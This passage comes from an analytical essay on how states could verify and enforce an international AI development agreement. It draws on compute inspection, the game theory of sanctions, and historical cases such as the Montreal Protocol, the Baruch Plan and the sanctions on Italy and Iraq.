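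The trade-off between transparency and security applies here too. Inspectors with access to a data centre might steal the models in it, which could be worth more to a rival than the agreement. Much of the research therefore seeks ways to check one fact about AI and reveal nothing else, as the sensor at the missile factory did. States would also have to trust any device used for this. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same chip, which would lock if the two processors gave conflicting results. They give the example of this duplication raising overhead from 5% to 10%, which they think would be bearable.

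Aarne and Petrie would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a state had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be over 99% for 5,000 sabotaged devices, about 10% for 100, and 0.1% for one. Sampling therefore works best against cheating that needs many chips, and less well against the theft of a powerful model, which might require only one compromised device.

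### What inspectors would struggle to see

Better algorithms are a harder problem because they reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability, and a few researchers can develop them without a large data centre. A limit that was safe one year could permit a dangerous model the next. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under inspection. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect verification of a technical limit does not show that the limit prevents the danger.

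A state could also use a model it already has to design better algorithms or weapons, and from outside this might look like any other use. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use, and suggest guarding the model closely enough that it never leaves a monitored data centre. This would not work for a model that has been stolen or freely published. Modifying a model takes far less computing than training one from scratch, so a small number of hidden chips could be enough to do it.

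Interviews and whistleblowers might help with both problems, because people know things that power meters cannot measure. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely secret until a senior scientist defected. A government would find it easier to screen and watch a small research team.

### What near-real-time monitoring would change

Cameras, sensors and secure processors could report continuously, reducing the time it takes to detect a violation from years to days. If a banned training run takes three months and others learn of it on the second day, they have almost three months to stop it. A state could still cut the connection or expel the inspectors, but that would warn the others. Continuous monitoring would also reassure states that want to comply and fear only that their rivals will not.

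Fast detection would help much less if the violation itself were fast. A state that needed only a week of extra computing to reach a decisive advantage could finish before a coalition agreed on how to respond. Continuous monitoring of declared sites would also reveal nothing about a hidden one. Under an agreement that only slowed development, monitoring could backfire by showing rivals how close they were.

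False alarms would also become a bigger problem. If monitors checked 1,000 data centres a day and wrongly flagged a compliant one once in every 1,000 checks, they would raise an average of one false alarm a day. States would need time to investigate each alarm before imposing any penalty, so punishment would come some time after detection.

In September 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, claimed that the United States could not verify a Chinese commitment to slow down. He is right that nobody has built a system that could confidently verify a broad commitment, and a promise to stop improving algorithms might never be verifiable. But inspectors could begin counting chips in known data centres with existing tools. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed them very soon, though they assume a great deal of political will. China would have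 to admit foreign inspectors, and the United States would presumably have to admit them to its own data centres in return. Sacks would do better to question whether either government would agree to that than whether verification is possible in principle.

### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, argued in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?*, that the risk of discovery alone does not deter a violator. The violator must also expect to lose more from the response than it gains from the violation.

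Evidence of a violation is often ambiguous enough to let a reluctant government do nothing. For example, the Montreal Protocol banned most uses of carbon tetrachloride (CCl4), which manufacturers use to make CFC-11, but still allows factories to use it as an ingredient in other chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* analysed about 12,000 air samples and found that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year. Those emissions could include leaks from permitted production as well as banned use, and the measurements alone cannot show how much came from each. Intelligence agencies could face the same doubt about a large data centre with a plausible civilian purpose.

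Governments may also prefer not to look too closely. Accusing a rival can end an agreement that is still doing some good, disrupt other negotiations and embarrass the leaders who signed it. Publishing evidence can also reveal how a government got it and make the next violation harder to catch, according to research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson that Coe and Vaynman cite. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Britain and the United States handled the Soviet biological weapons programme quietly, which supports that complaint, although they had other reasons for restraint at the time.

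Iraq illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to infer a violation that isn't happening. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing weapons programmes in 2002, but Iraq had hidden such programmes before, so they presumed it was doing so again. A treaty could make both mistakes less likely by stating in advance what counts as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate with inspectors could itself be one. This rule would make it harder for members to ignore a suspected violation, but it would also have put Iraq in breach for obstructing inspectors when it no longer had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying, which would give an innocent state less reason to refuse. However, the inspectors in Iraq were also supposed to be neutral, and the CIA infiltrated their teams.

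## Why would other states carry out a punishment that costs them too?

Once a coalition knows that a state has cheated, each member must decide whether to help punish it. States that impose sanctions lose exports, supplies and sometimes a useful friendship. Suppose a state would lose 2 points by joining the sanctions and gain 5 points if the violator complied again. If its joining raises the chance of compliance by only 10 percentage points, its expected gain is 0.5 points, which is less than the 2 it would lose, so it stays out. Keeping the agreement but leaving others to punish defectors is called second-order free-riding.

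If ten such states all join, success is certain and each ends up 3 points better off. But any one of them could stay out, lose nothing and still have a 90% chance of the 5 points, which is worth 4.5. Each state therefore does better by staying out while the others join, which makes enforcement itself a prisoner's dilemma.

A state in this position will join only if membership brings it a separate benefit worth at least 1.5 points, such as aid, access to markets or the goodwill of an ally. The coalition could also threaten to sanction members that refuse to help, as in Alexander's imaginary country where everyone must punish those who will not punish. But carrying out that threat would also hurt the states imposing the sanctions. Drezner (2000) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that a coalition has good reason to threaten deserters but much less reason to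 punish them once they have left.

This problem is smaller for large states. If a large state's participation raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points, the state would gain 2.5 points and lose 2, so it would join without any inducement.

### The temptation to forgive

Even a coalition that has started to punish a violator may not finish. Suppose the violator offers to comply if the others lift sanctions at once. Accepting gives each member what it wanted and ends its losses from the sanctions. Refusing mainly keeps later threats credible, which benefits every member, but each would prefer that the others bear the losses.

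A state is less deterred from cheating if it expects the others to forgive it. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9 and a detection lag of three periods, five periods of renewed building were enough to deter cheating. If the others usually stop after two, a state gains more by cheating than by complying.

The folk theorems, a set of results in game theory, hold that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any cooperative outcome if they expect to keep meeting. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that these results assume the players cannot renegotiate, whereas governments often do. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if its members would never all prefer to cancel a punishment and start afresh. Two players can sustain full cooperation under such an agreement, but with three or more it may be impossible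 to design a treaty that does so.

States can more easily sustain a temporary punishment if they benefit from it, for example because the violator must compensate them before they readmit it. Permanent punishment does not solve the problem, because it gives the violator no reason to stop.

### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each member finds worthwhile to join, keep and enforce without a higher authority. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study such agreements. One is a repeated game in which punishments must be renegotiation-proof. The other jointly determines the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders. Both models imply that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can achieve little more than no cooperation would.

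A simplified version of the second model shows why. It has 20 identical states, and each can take an action, such as cutting pollution or enforcing a ban, that gives 1 point to every state including itself. A state gives up more than 1 point to take the action, so no state would take it alone. States first decide whether to join a treaty, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group.

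If each state that acts gives every state 1 point, at a cost to itself of 2.5 points, the treaty will have three members. Each member gets 3 points, for a net gain of 0.5. If one left, the other two would get only 2 points each by continuing, which is less than their cost, so they would stop, and the state that left would lose its gain too. A treaty with four members is unstable because one can leave knowing that the other three will continue. It would then get 3 points at no cost, instead of a net 1.5 as a member.

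| Cost of acting | Members in a stable treaty | Gain per state if all 20 acted | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 17.5 | 15% |
| 7.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 40% |
| 12.5 | 13 | 7.5 | 65% |

The treaty has the fewest members when cooperation would be most valuable. If acting requires little sacrifice, a few members will keep acting whatever the others do, so everyone else can safely leave the work to them. When it requires a large sacrifice, the group is worth keeping only if it has many members, and each member knows that leaving would end the group.

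Barrett argues that only stiff penalties can deter free-riding where cooperation would bring the largest gains. Such penalties also cost the punishers more, so the threat to impose them is harder to believe.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Karp and Zhao (2006), in *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol*, a preliminary draft, call the standard model "neither plausible nor descriptive". The model overstates the power of treaties by assuming that signing one solves the collective action problem among its members, but understates it by assuming that a treaty cannot prescribe specific actions. Adding a fixed obligation alone would not help. If members had to act whatever happened, no state's departure would change what the others did, and typically no state would join.

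Karp and Zhao propose letting treaty members pay a fine instead of meeting their obligations when their costs turn out to be high. In their model, a smaller fine usually attracts more members, and at some levels of the fine every country signs. That might suit a climate treaty, but a ban on a dangerous weapon would achieve little if states could buy an exemption.

The model also leaves out a possible advantage of arms agreements, which is that only a few states may be able to build the weapon. Barrett thinks cooperation is often easier in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. But sanctions may need the help of many trading partners that are not close to building the weapon.

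### How trade restrictions change the choice

In a 1997 paper, Barrett examined treaties whose members restrict trade with countries that stay outside. These restrictions can make joining worthwhile by giving members a separate benefit, which grows as more states join.

The state in the earlier example, which would lose 1.5 points by joining, is one of 20. Members close their markets to outsiders, and access to each member's market is worth 0.25 points to this state. With four members already in, joining gains it 1 point of trade, which is too little. With eight, it gains 2 points, so it joins. The tipping point is six members, where the gain equals the loss. Below six, states leave and the treaty collapses, while above six, each new member gives the remaining states another reason to join.

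A full trade ban has a higher tipping point, because a state that joins must also give up its trade with every state still outside. If each of those markets is also worth 0.25 points, the state will not join until 13 of the other 19 have. A treaty can avoid this problem by taking effect only once enough states have ratified it, so that no state has to cut off trade while membership is small.

Barrett describes joining a treaty backed by trade sanctions as a coordination game, in which every state prefers to join if enough others do. Providing the shared benefit is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the threat of lost trade deters states from defecting as long as they believe it.

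This result may not hold when countries differ. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much pollution harms them. In the model, the threat of an embargo on free riders secures full participation in some cases, but in others it is unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

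### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to use such a threat. It took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the restricted chemicals, had ratified it. Its members could not import those chemicals from non-members from 1990, or export the chemicals to them from 1993. The ban later covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it followed the treaty's rules, so the ban targeted free-riding more than refusal to sign. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

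The Montreal Protocol's threat of trade sanctions was believable because members had their own reasons to carry it out. If they cut CFC production while outsiders did not, factories and sales would move abroad, and members would lose business without saving the ozone layer. Barrett calls this trade leakage and considers it the main reason the sanctions were credible. Most sanctions don't protect the states that impose them from a loss like this.

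The treaty's members also used the threat of trade restrictions to keep Russia compliant in the 1990s, when it threatened not to comply, although Barrett says their threat was more implicit than explicit. He argues that a treaty able to deter states from staying out can deter cheating at no extra cost, because the most a cheat can do is behave like an outsider, and smaller violations need only smaller penalties. This reasoning is less convincing for weapons, because a secret violator can arm while its rivals show restraint, which an open outsider could not expect. The later CFC-11 violation in China also shows that hidden production can go undetected even under a universal treaty.

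The trade ban is only one of several explanations for the Montreal Protocol's success. Replacing the chemicals it restricted turned out to be cheap. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run and bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if no other country acted. On those figures, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and chemical companies could expect to sell the substitutes.

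Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol and more difficulty paying for it. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the poorer countries' costs, and China and India joined the agreement in the next two years. Barrett thinks this money also made the threat of sanctions fairer, since some countries that damage the environment may have little interest in protecting it.

The treaty's history cannot show how much the ban, the fund and the cheap substitutes each contributed, because all three arrived within a few years of each other. The ban probably mattered most for countries that were undecided. A ban on a technology that promised decisive advantage would have to outweigh a large sacrifice, which this one did not.

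### Climate clubs

Climate agreements are a harder test, because cutting emissions costs much more. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a group of countries that would each set a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with tariffs from 0% to 10%. No region joined without a tariff.

| Minimum carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | Effect of the tariff |
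|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most regions join even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | All join at a tariff of around 2% to 3% |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff secures more than 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some stay out even at 10% |

A higher minimum carbon price makes club membership more expensive but does not increase the tariff penalty for staying out. At medium tariffs, a club with a minimum price of $100 achieves a lower average price worldwide than one with a minimum of $50, because most countries would rather pay the tariff than join.

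In one example, the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined. Joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but would gain it $44.1 billion if members charged outsiders a 4% tariff. Of the difference, $15.6 billion is what members' tariffs would cost the United States if it stayed out, and $36.7 billion is what it would gain as a member by taxing imports from countries still outside. The $36.7 billion gain disappears once everyone joins.

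These tariffs avoid second-order free-riding because they benefit the countries that impose them. A large buyer that imposes a small tariff can push down the price it pays foreign sellers, and the saving can exceed the loss from reduced trade. Nordhaus contrasts this with most sanctions, which hurt both sides. The benefit depends on the tariff being small, so his results do not support a total cutoff, in which the country imposing it gives up all its gains from the trade.

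Nordhaus also assumes in his model that nobody retaliates, and he would rewrite trade law to forbid retaliation. He warns that such a regime would endanger the open trading system, and he presents the model as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal. In practice, a large country hit by a tariff would probably respond with its own, which could turn the coalition's profit into a loss.

### The European carbon levy

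The closest real policy is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel, cement and aluminium. At first, importers only had to report those emissions. The charge applies to goods imported from January 2026, but importers start buying the certificates to pay for it in 2027. They can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad, which gives foreign governments a reason to collect the money themselves.

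Some governments have moved in that direction. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025, and Turkey passed a climate law that July providing for a carbon market. In May 2025 Britain and the EU agreed to work towards linking their carbon markets, which would let them exempt each other from their levies. But China had been planning its expansion for years, and Britain already had a carbon price, so it is hard to tell how much the levy contributed.

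Other states resisted the levy. Russia challenged it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and India has repeatedly objected to it. In a joint statement with the United States on trade that August, the EU promised to consider applying the levy more flexibly.

Nordhaus would not expect a levy of this kind to bring in many members. It covers only the carbon in traded goods, while much of a country's pollution comes from things it does not export. Coal-fired power stations, for example, are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. The policy was designed largely to stop European industry from moving abroad, so it could succeed with only modest effects on other governments, but such effects would be weak evidence that trade pressure can hold an ambitious agreement together.

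### People who punish at their own expense

Laboratory experiments suggest that some people will punish free riders even when they gain nothing by it. In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported an experiment with 240 students in groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money per round to keep or invest in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group gained but the investor lost 0.6. In some rounds students could also pay to punish each other, and each unit they spent took 3 from the target. The groups changed every round, so a student who punished someone would not benefit if that person behaved better later.

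More than four-fifths of the students punished someone at least once. In most cases, a student who had invested more than average punished one who had invested less. In the last round with punishment, 39% of students invested everything they had, while 59% invested nothing in the last round without it.

People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a similar game in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In some cities, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, many students punished people who had invested at least as much as they did. Some of this may have been revenge for earlier punishment. With punishment available, average investment ranged from 18 units out of 20 in Boston to under 6 in Athens.

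Sanctions could backfire because a violator can retaliate against the states that led them, and those same states uphold the agreement. A coalition might discourage retaliation by compensating members that suffer it, but this makes enforcement more expensive.

These experiments show that anger can lead people to punish others even when it costs them a little money. They are weaker evidence about governments, which answer to exporters and voters and may face losses in the billions. The students also knew exactly who had contributed what, whereas states often have to argue about whether a violation happened.

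### The Baruch Plan and automatic punishment

If states are likely to hesitate or forgive, they can agree on the punishment in advance and give nobody the power to block it. The United States proposed this in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the plan, presented by Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, and violators would face swift and certain penalties. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto decisions in the UN Security Council, but Baruch said there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

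The Soviet Union rejected the American plan. Without a veto, a majority made up largely of American allies could have voted to punish it. The plan would also have let the United States keep its bombs until the new controls were working, while inspectors entered Soviet territory. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

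Punishing a great power could mean war, and no voting rule would make other states more willing to fight. Disagreement over the veto was probably not the decisive obstacle to the Baruch Plan. Stalin already had a bomb programme under way and had little reason to accept an agreement that left only the Americans armed. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought the penalty clause only gave Moscow another reason to refuse.

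Removing a veto stops a violator from blocking its own punishment, but the other states still bear the cost of carrying it out. The League of Nations promised to cut off trade with aggressors automatically, but its members soon claimed the right to decide for themselves whether to take part. Making sanctions the default, as the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did, helps when states hesitate to vote for them, but each government must still enforce the sanctions at home.

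### When sanctioning coalitions hold

Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, studied 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and found that one state usually organised the effort while others had reasons to free-ride on it. The leader gained their help with threats or with benefits in some other area. These threats or benefits supply the 1.5 points that the reluctant state needed in the opening example, provided that state believes the leader will follow through.

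Martin argues that a state leading sanctions can convince others it will follow through by choosing sanctions that are costly to itself or by committing itself through an international institution, because either makes backing down more embarrassing. In her data, costly sanctions were associated with high levels of cooperation. She cautions that the sample may be biased, because sanctions may never start when no state is willing to lead, and those cases would be missing from the data.

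States often do not join sanctions led by another state, and the coalitions that do form can achieve little. Drezner examined sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and found that more than half of the 110 episodes in his main tests involved no cooperation with the leading state, and only ten involved a great deal. He also found that when states cooperated without the backing of an international organisation, targets conceded less than they did to a single state acting alone.

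Among sanctions without an organisation's support, those imposed by one state cost the target about 1% of its national income on average, and those with the most cooperation cost it about 3.3%. Too little damage therefore does not explain the poor results of broad coalitions. Drezner concludes that targets wait for such coalitions to break up.

The American grain embargo of the Soviet Union in 1980 is his main example. Eight days after President Carter announced it, the other large exporters promised to limit their own sales. A few days later the Soviets offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina withdrew. In April it signed a five-year deal. Australia and Canada then began to sell more, the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons of grain that year, and President Reagan ended the embargo in 1981. Each departure made it more costly and less useful for the rest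 to continue, so the tipping point that helps a trade coalition grow can also speed its collapse.

Coalitions backed by an international organisation did better than those without such backing. Drezner attributes this mainly to reassurance. Members that meet regularly can see that the others are still taking part, and leaders can tell exporters at home that the government is bound by a common decision. Organisations can also pass money to the states that suffer most, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. He thinks these methods matter more than punishing members that leave.

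Drezner's estimates imply that an organisation's support does little more than offset the disadvantage of a broad coalition. When sanctions do the same economic damage, the broadest coalitions with such support do only slightly better than a single state, although their sanctions usually do more damage. The sample is also small, with an organisation involved in just 24 episodes. And organisations may prefer to back sanctions that already have firm support, so their approval may partly reflect a coalition's strength rather than create it.

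## Have sanctions, including near-total cutoffs, stopped weapons programmes?

Sanctions have usually failed to stop weapons programmes that were already under way. They seem to work better as a threat that keeps states from starting one, but successful threats are much harder to count.

The most often quoted figure, that sanctions succeed about a third of the time, comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). The book surveys 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000, with goals ranging from modest changes of policy to the removal of a government. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. A case can therefore count as a success even if the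 target made only some of the concessions and the sanctions were only part of the reason.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed in 115 cases. He accepted five. He attributed the outcomes of 18 others to direct or indirect force. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate. This reduces the success rate from 34% to about 4%.

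Much of the gap arises because the two sides count different things. Pape asks whether sanctions can achieve a political goal by themselves, so he rejects a case if force explains the result better. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the survey, replied that governments usually combine sanctions with other measures, and that her team was measuring what sanctions added. A coalition enforcing an arms agreement would probably also have inspectors and armed forces, so Elliott's standard is closer to its situation. But by Pape's standard, such a coalition should expect little from sanctions alone.

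The success rate also varies with the target. According to figures in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases when the two sides had been on cordial terms and 18% when they had been antagonists. The rate was 47% against democracies and 27% against autocracies. Successful sanctions took 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.5.

### Larger databases

*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. The number of sanctions in force grew by 31% in 2021, 25% in 2022 and 23% in 2023, partly because governments seldom lift old ones. Economic pressure did not necessarily grow at the same rate, because one dispute can produce many official documents and therefore many cases.

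The database classifies the outcome for each goal as total success, partial success, a negotiated settlement, failure or ongoing. The ongoing cases make any overall success rate hard to interpret. If 20 out of 100 sanctions had succeeded, 30 had failed and 50 were still in force, the success rate would be 40% of the finished cases but only 20% of all cases. Some of the ongoing cases will succeed, so 20% is too low. But failures tend to last longer than successes, so the ongoing cases probably include a higher proportion of failures than the finished ones, which would make 40% too high. Yalcin and colleagues call the effectiveness of sanctions an open question.

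Their database also leaves out threats. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset includes them and covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Researchers who study threats find that targets often give in before any sanctions begin. But many TIES cases are trade disputes, in which a government might have to give up a subsidy. Its willingness to do that is weak evidence that it would give up a weapon on which it thinks its survival depends.

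### Why the failures are easier to see

If the threat of sanctions deters a state, the sanctions are never imposed, so most of these counts leave the case out. Suppose 30 governments want to build a forbidden weapon, and the threat of sanctions deters 18 of them. The other 12 go ahead, and sanctions then stop two. Counting only imposed sanctions would give a success rate of two in 12, or 17%, although the policy stopped 20 of the 30 governments.

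The governments that go ahead are also the hardest to dissuade. They knew sanctions were likely and decided the weapon was worth it, so they have little reason to change their minds when sanctions arrive. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of a book on American nuclear policy, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compares this with speeding fines. The number of tickets police write does not measure how well the law works, because it leaves out the drivers who slowed down to avoid a ticket.

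Sanctions can still change the mind of a government that misjudged them. It may have thought nobody would impose them, or expected only one country to do so when dozens did.

Supporters of sanctions could use this reasoning to explain away any failure, and could credit the threat for every country without a bomb, including the many that never wanted one. Better evidence would be that the states most exposed to the threat held back more than others, and began to do so when the threat became believable.

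### Miller's study of nuclear sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for that pattern in countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He also compiled a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He places the turning point in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws, in 1976 and 1977, that cut off American aid under certain conditions to countries that traded in the technology for making bomb material. Presidents could still waive the penalties, but a government thinking of building a bomb now had good reason to expect them.

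Nearly a dozen countries started a nuclear weapons programme between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so after 1980, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. He argues that sanctions since then have deterred states that depended on the United States from starting programmes, but have not stopped the states that went ahead. Those states were inward-looking regimes with less to lose from American sanctions.

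His 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a programme that had already begun. The sanctions worked in three, or 14%. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002. As Saunders and colleagues describe the theory, sanctions work only if the threat is believable and the target depends heavily on the United States. Dependence can come from trade, economic and military aid, or the presence of American troops.

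South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when he feared that American troops would leave. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger American financing for South Korea's nuclear power stations and the two countries' wider relationship, and he cancelled it in early 1976. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 and 1977 to stop similar work. It later resumed some of that work, and the United States made it shut down a research reactor in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected.

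Both governments had launched their programmes before Congress acted, when they had less reason to expect punishment. This fits the idea that sanctions can stop an existing programme if its leaders underestimated the risk. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller draws the same conclusion from case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan.

Civilian nuclear power can add to this dependence. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which countries usually import from a few large suppliers, so a government that builds a bomb may lose the fuel for its power stations. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, names Japan, South Korea and Sweden among the countries influenced by this threat. Sweden is a less clear example, since it stopped partly because its politicians could not agree on whether they wanted a bomb.

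### Was it the sanctions?

Dependence on the United States often comes with American protection, and a protected state has less need for a bomb. South Korea could give up its programme partly because American troops stayed. Miller's comparison of the periods before and after 1976 partly answers this objection. American allies had protection in both periods, so protection alone does not explain why dependent states became more cautious after 1976.

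But other things changed at about the same time. In the same set of reviews, Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed by exporters of nuclear technology in the mid-1970s, made the equipment for a bomb harder to buy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had taken effect in 1970 and was gaining members. Miller's statistical results are similar whether or not he accounts for treaty membership, which suggests that the treaty was not the whole explanation.

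Andrew Coe, another reviewer, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. Both superpowers came to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and Coe argues that neither could have stopped it alone. If the United States had let its friends build bombs, Moscow would have let its friends do the same. Soviet cooperation also meant that a state facing American sanctions could not easily get the technology from Moscow.

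Coe also doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. American inducements did not work on France or Pakistan, but both expected to receive the benefits whether or not they gave up their programmes, so the inducements gave them no reason to comply.

The threat of sanctions very probably deterred some states, but nobody can say how many. The threat also came from one country with unusual influence over its allies. A coalition would need something stronger to stop a state outside its influence.

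### Three near-total cutoffs

International organisations have come closest to a total economic cutoff in the following cases. The first was a response to an invasion rather than a weapons programme, but it is the only time the League of Nations tried to enforce its promise of an automatic cutoff.

| | Italy, 1935–36 | Iraq, 1990–2003 | North Korea, since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joint economic sanctions | 46 days after the invasion of Ethiopia | 4 days after the invasion of Kuwait | 5 days after the first nuclear test |
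| Near-total cutoff | Never | 4 days after the invasion | 11 years after the first test |
| Largest gaps | Oil, coal, steel and the Suez Canal | Smuggling and, from 1996, approved oil sales | Trade with China and later Russia, and cybertheft |
| Result | Italy completed its conquest | Iraq's weapons programmes ended, after a war and inspections | North Korea built dozens of warheads |

### Italy, 1935–36

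In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson called the boycott an "economic, peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" that no modern nation could resist, as Hufbauer and colleagues recount. Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant put the idea into law. If a member went to war in breach of the Covenant, the others promised to immediately end all trade, financial dealings and personal contact with it.

Italy invaded Ethiopia, also a member of the League, on 3 October 1935. Within days the League's Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about 50 governments agreed to act. From 18 November they banned arms sales and loans to Italy, banned imports from it, and stopped selling it certain materials, such as rubber, tin and nickel. They did not apply Article 16 as written, since they went on selling Italy oil, coal and steel. Britain could have closed the Suez Canal, through which Italy sent its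 troops and supplies, but left it open.

The United States, Germany and Japan were outside the League. Austria, Hungary and Albania belonged to it but refused to join the sanctions. The American government asked its oil companies not to profit from the war, but their sales to Italy rose. League members could therefore argue that an oil embargo would only hand the business to the Americans. Britain and France also held back because they feared that Mussolini would treat an oil embargo as an act of war, and because they hoped for his help against Germany. In December their foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer him a large part of Ethiopia, but the plan collapsed when French newspapers published it.

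A League committee reported in February 1936 that an oil embargo would take effect within three to three and a half months if the United States limited its oil sales to their usual level. If that estimate was right, an embargo that began with the other sanctions in November would have started to hurt Italy by early March, before Italian troops captured the Ethiopian capital on 5 May. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. This account is second-hand, and Mussolini may have exaggerated, but Italy produced almost no oil of its own.

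Sanctions reduced Italy's exports and drained its gold, but they also helped Mussolini rally the public. Hundreds of thousands of Italians gave the state their gold wedding rings in a ceremony he organised that December. Italian civilians suffered fairly little in the eight months before the League lifted the sanctions, and far less than Ethiopians, whom Italy bombed and gassed while the League debated an oil embargo.

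The case is weak evidence against a total cutoff, because nobody tried one. It is stronger evidence against relying on an automatic clause, because members chose the measures they could bear and left out the one that might have worked, even though Article 16 formally gave them no discretion.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

The cutoff of Iraq was much faster and more complete. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and on 6 August the United Nations Security Council banned almost all trade and financial dealings with it, apart from medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Navies stopped ships going to and from Iraq, and Turkey and Saudi Arabia shut the pipelines that carried its oil. The Soviet Union, which had been Iraq's main arms supplier, voted for the embargo, so Iraq had no great power to turn to.

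Even so, Iraq stayed in Kuwait. In December 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably work but, judging by past cases, would need one to two years. The coalition went to war in January, so nobody knows whether they were right. Meanwhile, Iraq had begun a crash programme to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. Bombing interrupted the work. A fast cutoff can therefore lead a state to hurry, especially if it also expects an attack.

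After the war the Security Council kept the embargo but changed its purpose. Iraq now had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, under inspection, before it could sell oil freely again. The embargo lasted until May 2003, two months after the United States and its allies invaded.

The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no significant stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its chemical weapons stocks that year, and given up its biological programme by about 1996. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted above all to get the sanctions lifted and had meant to rebuild some of these programmes afterwards.

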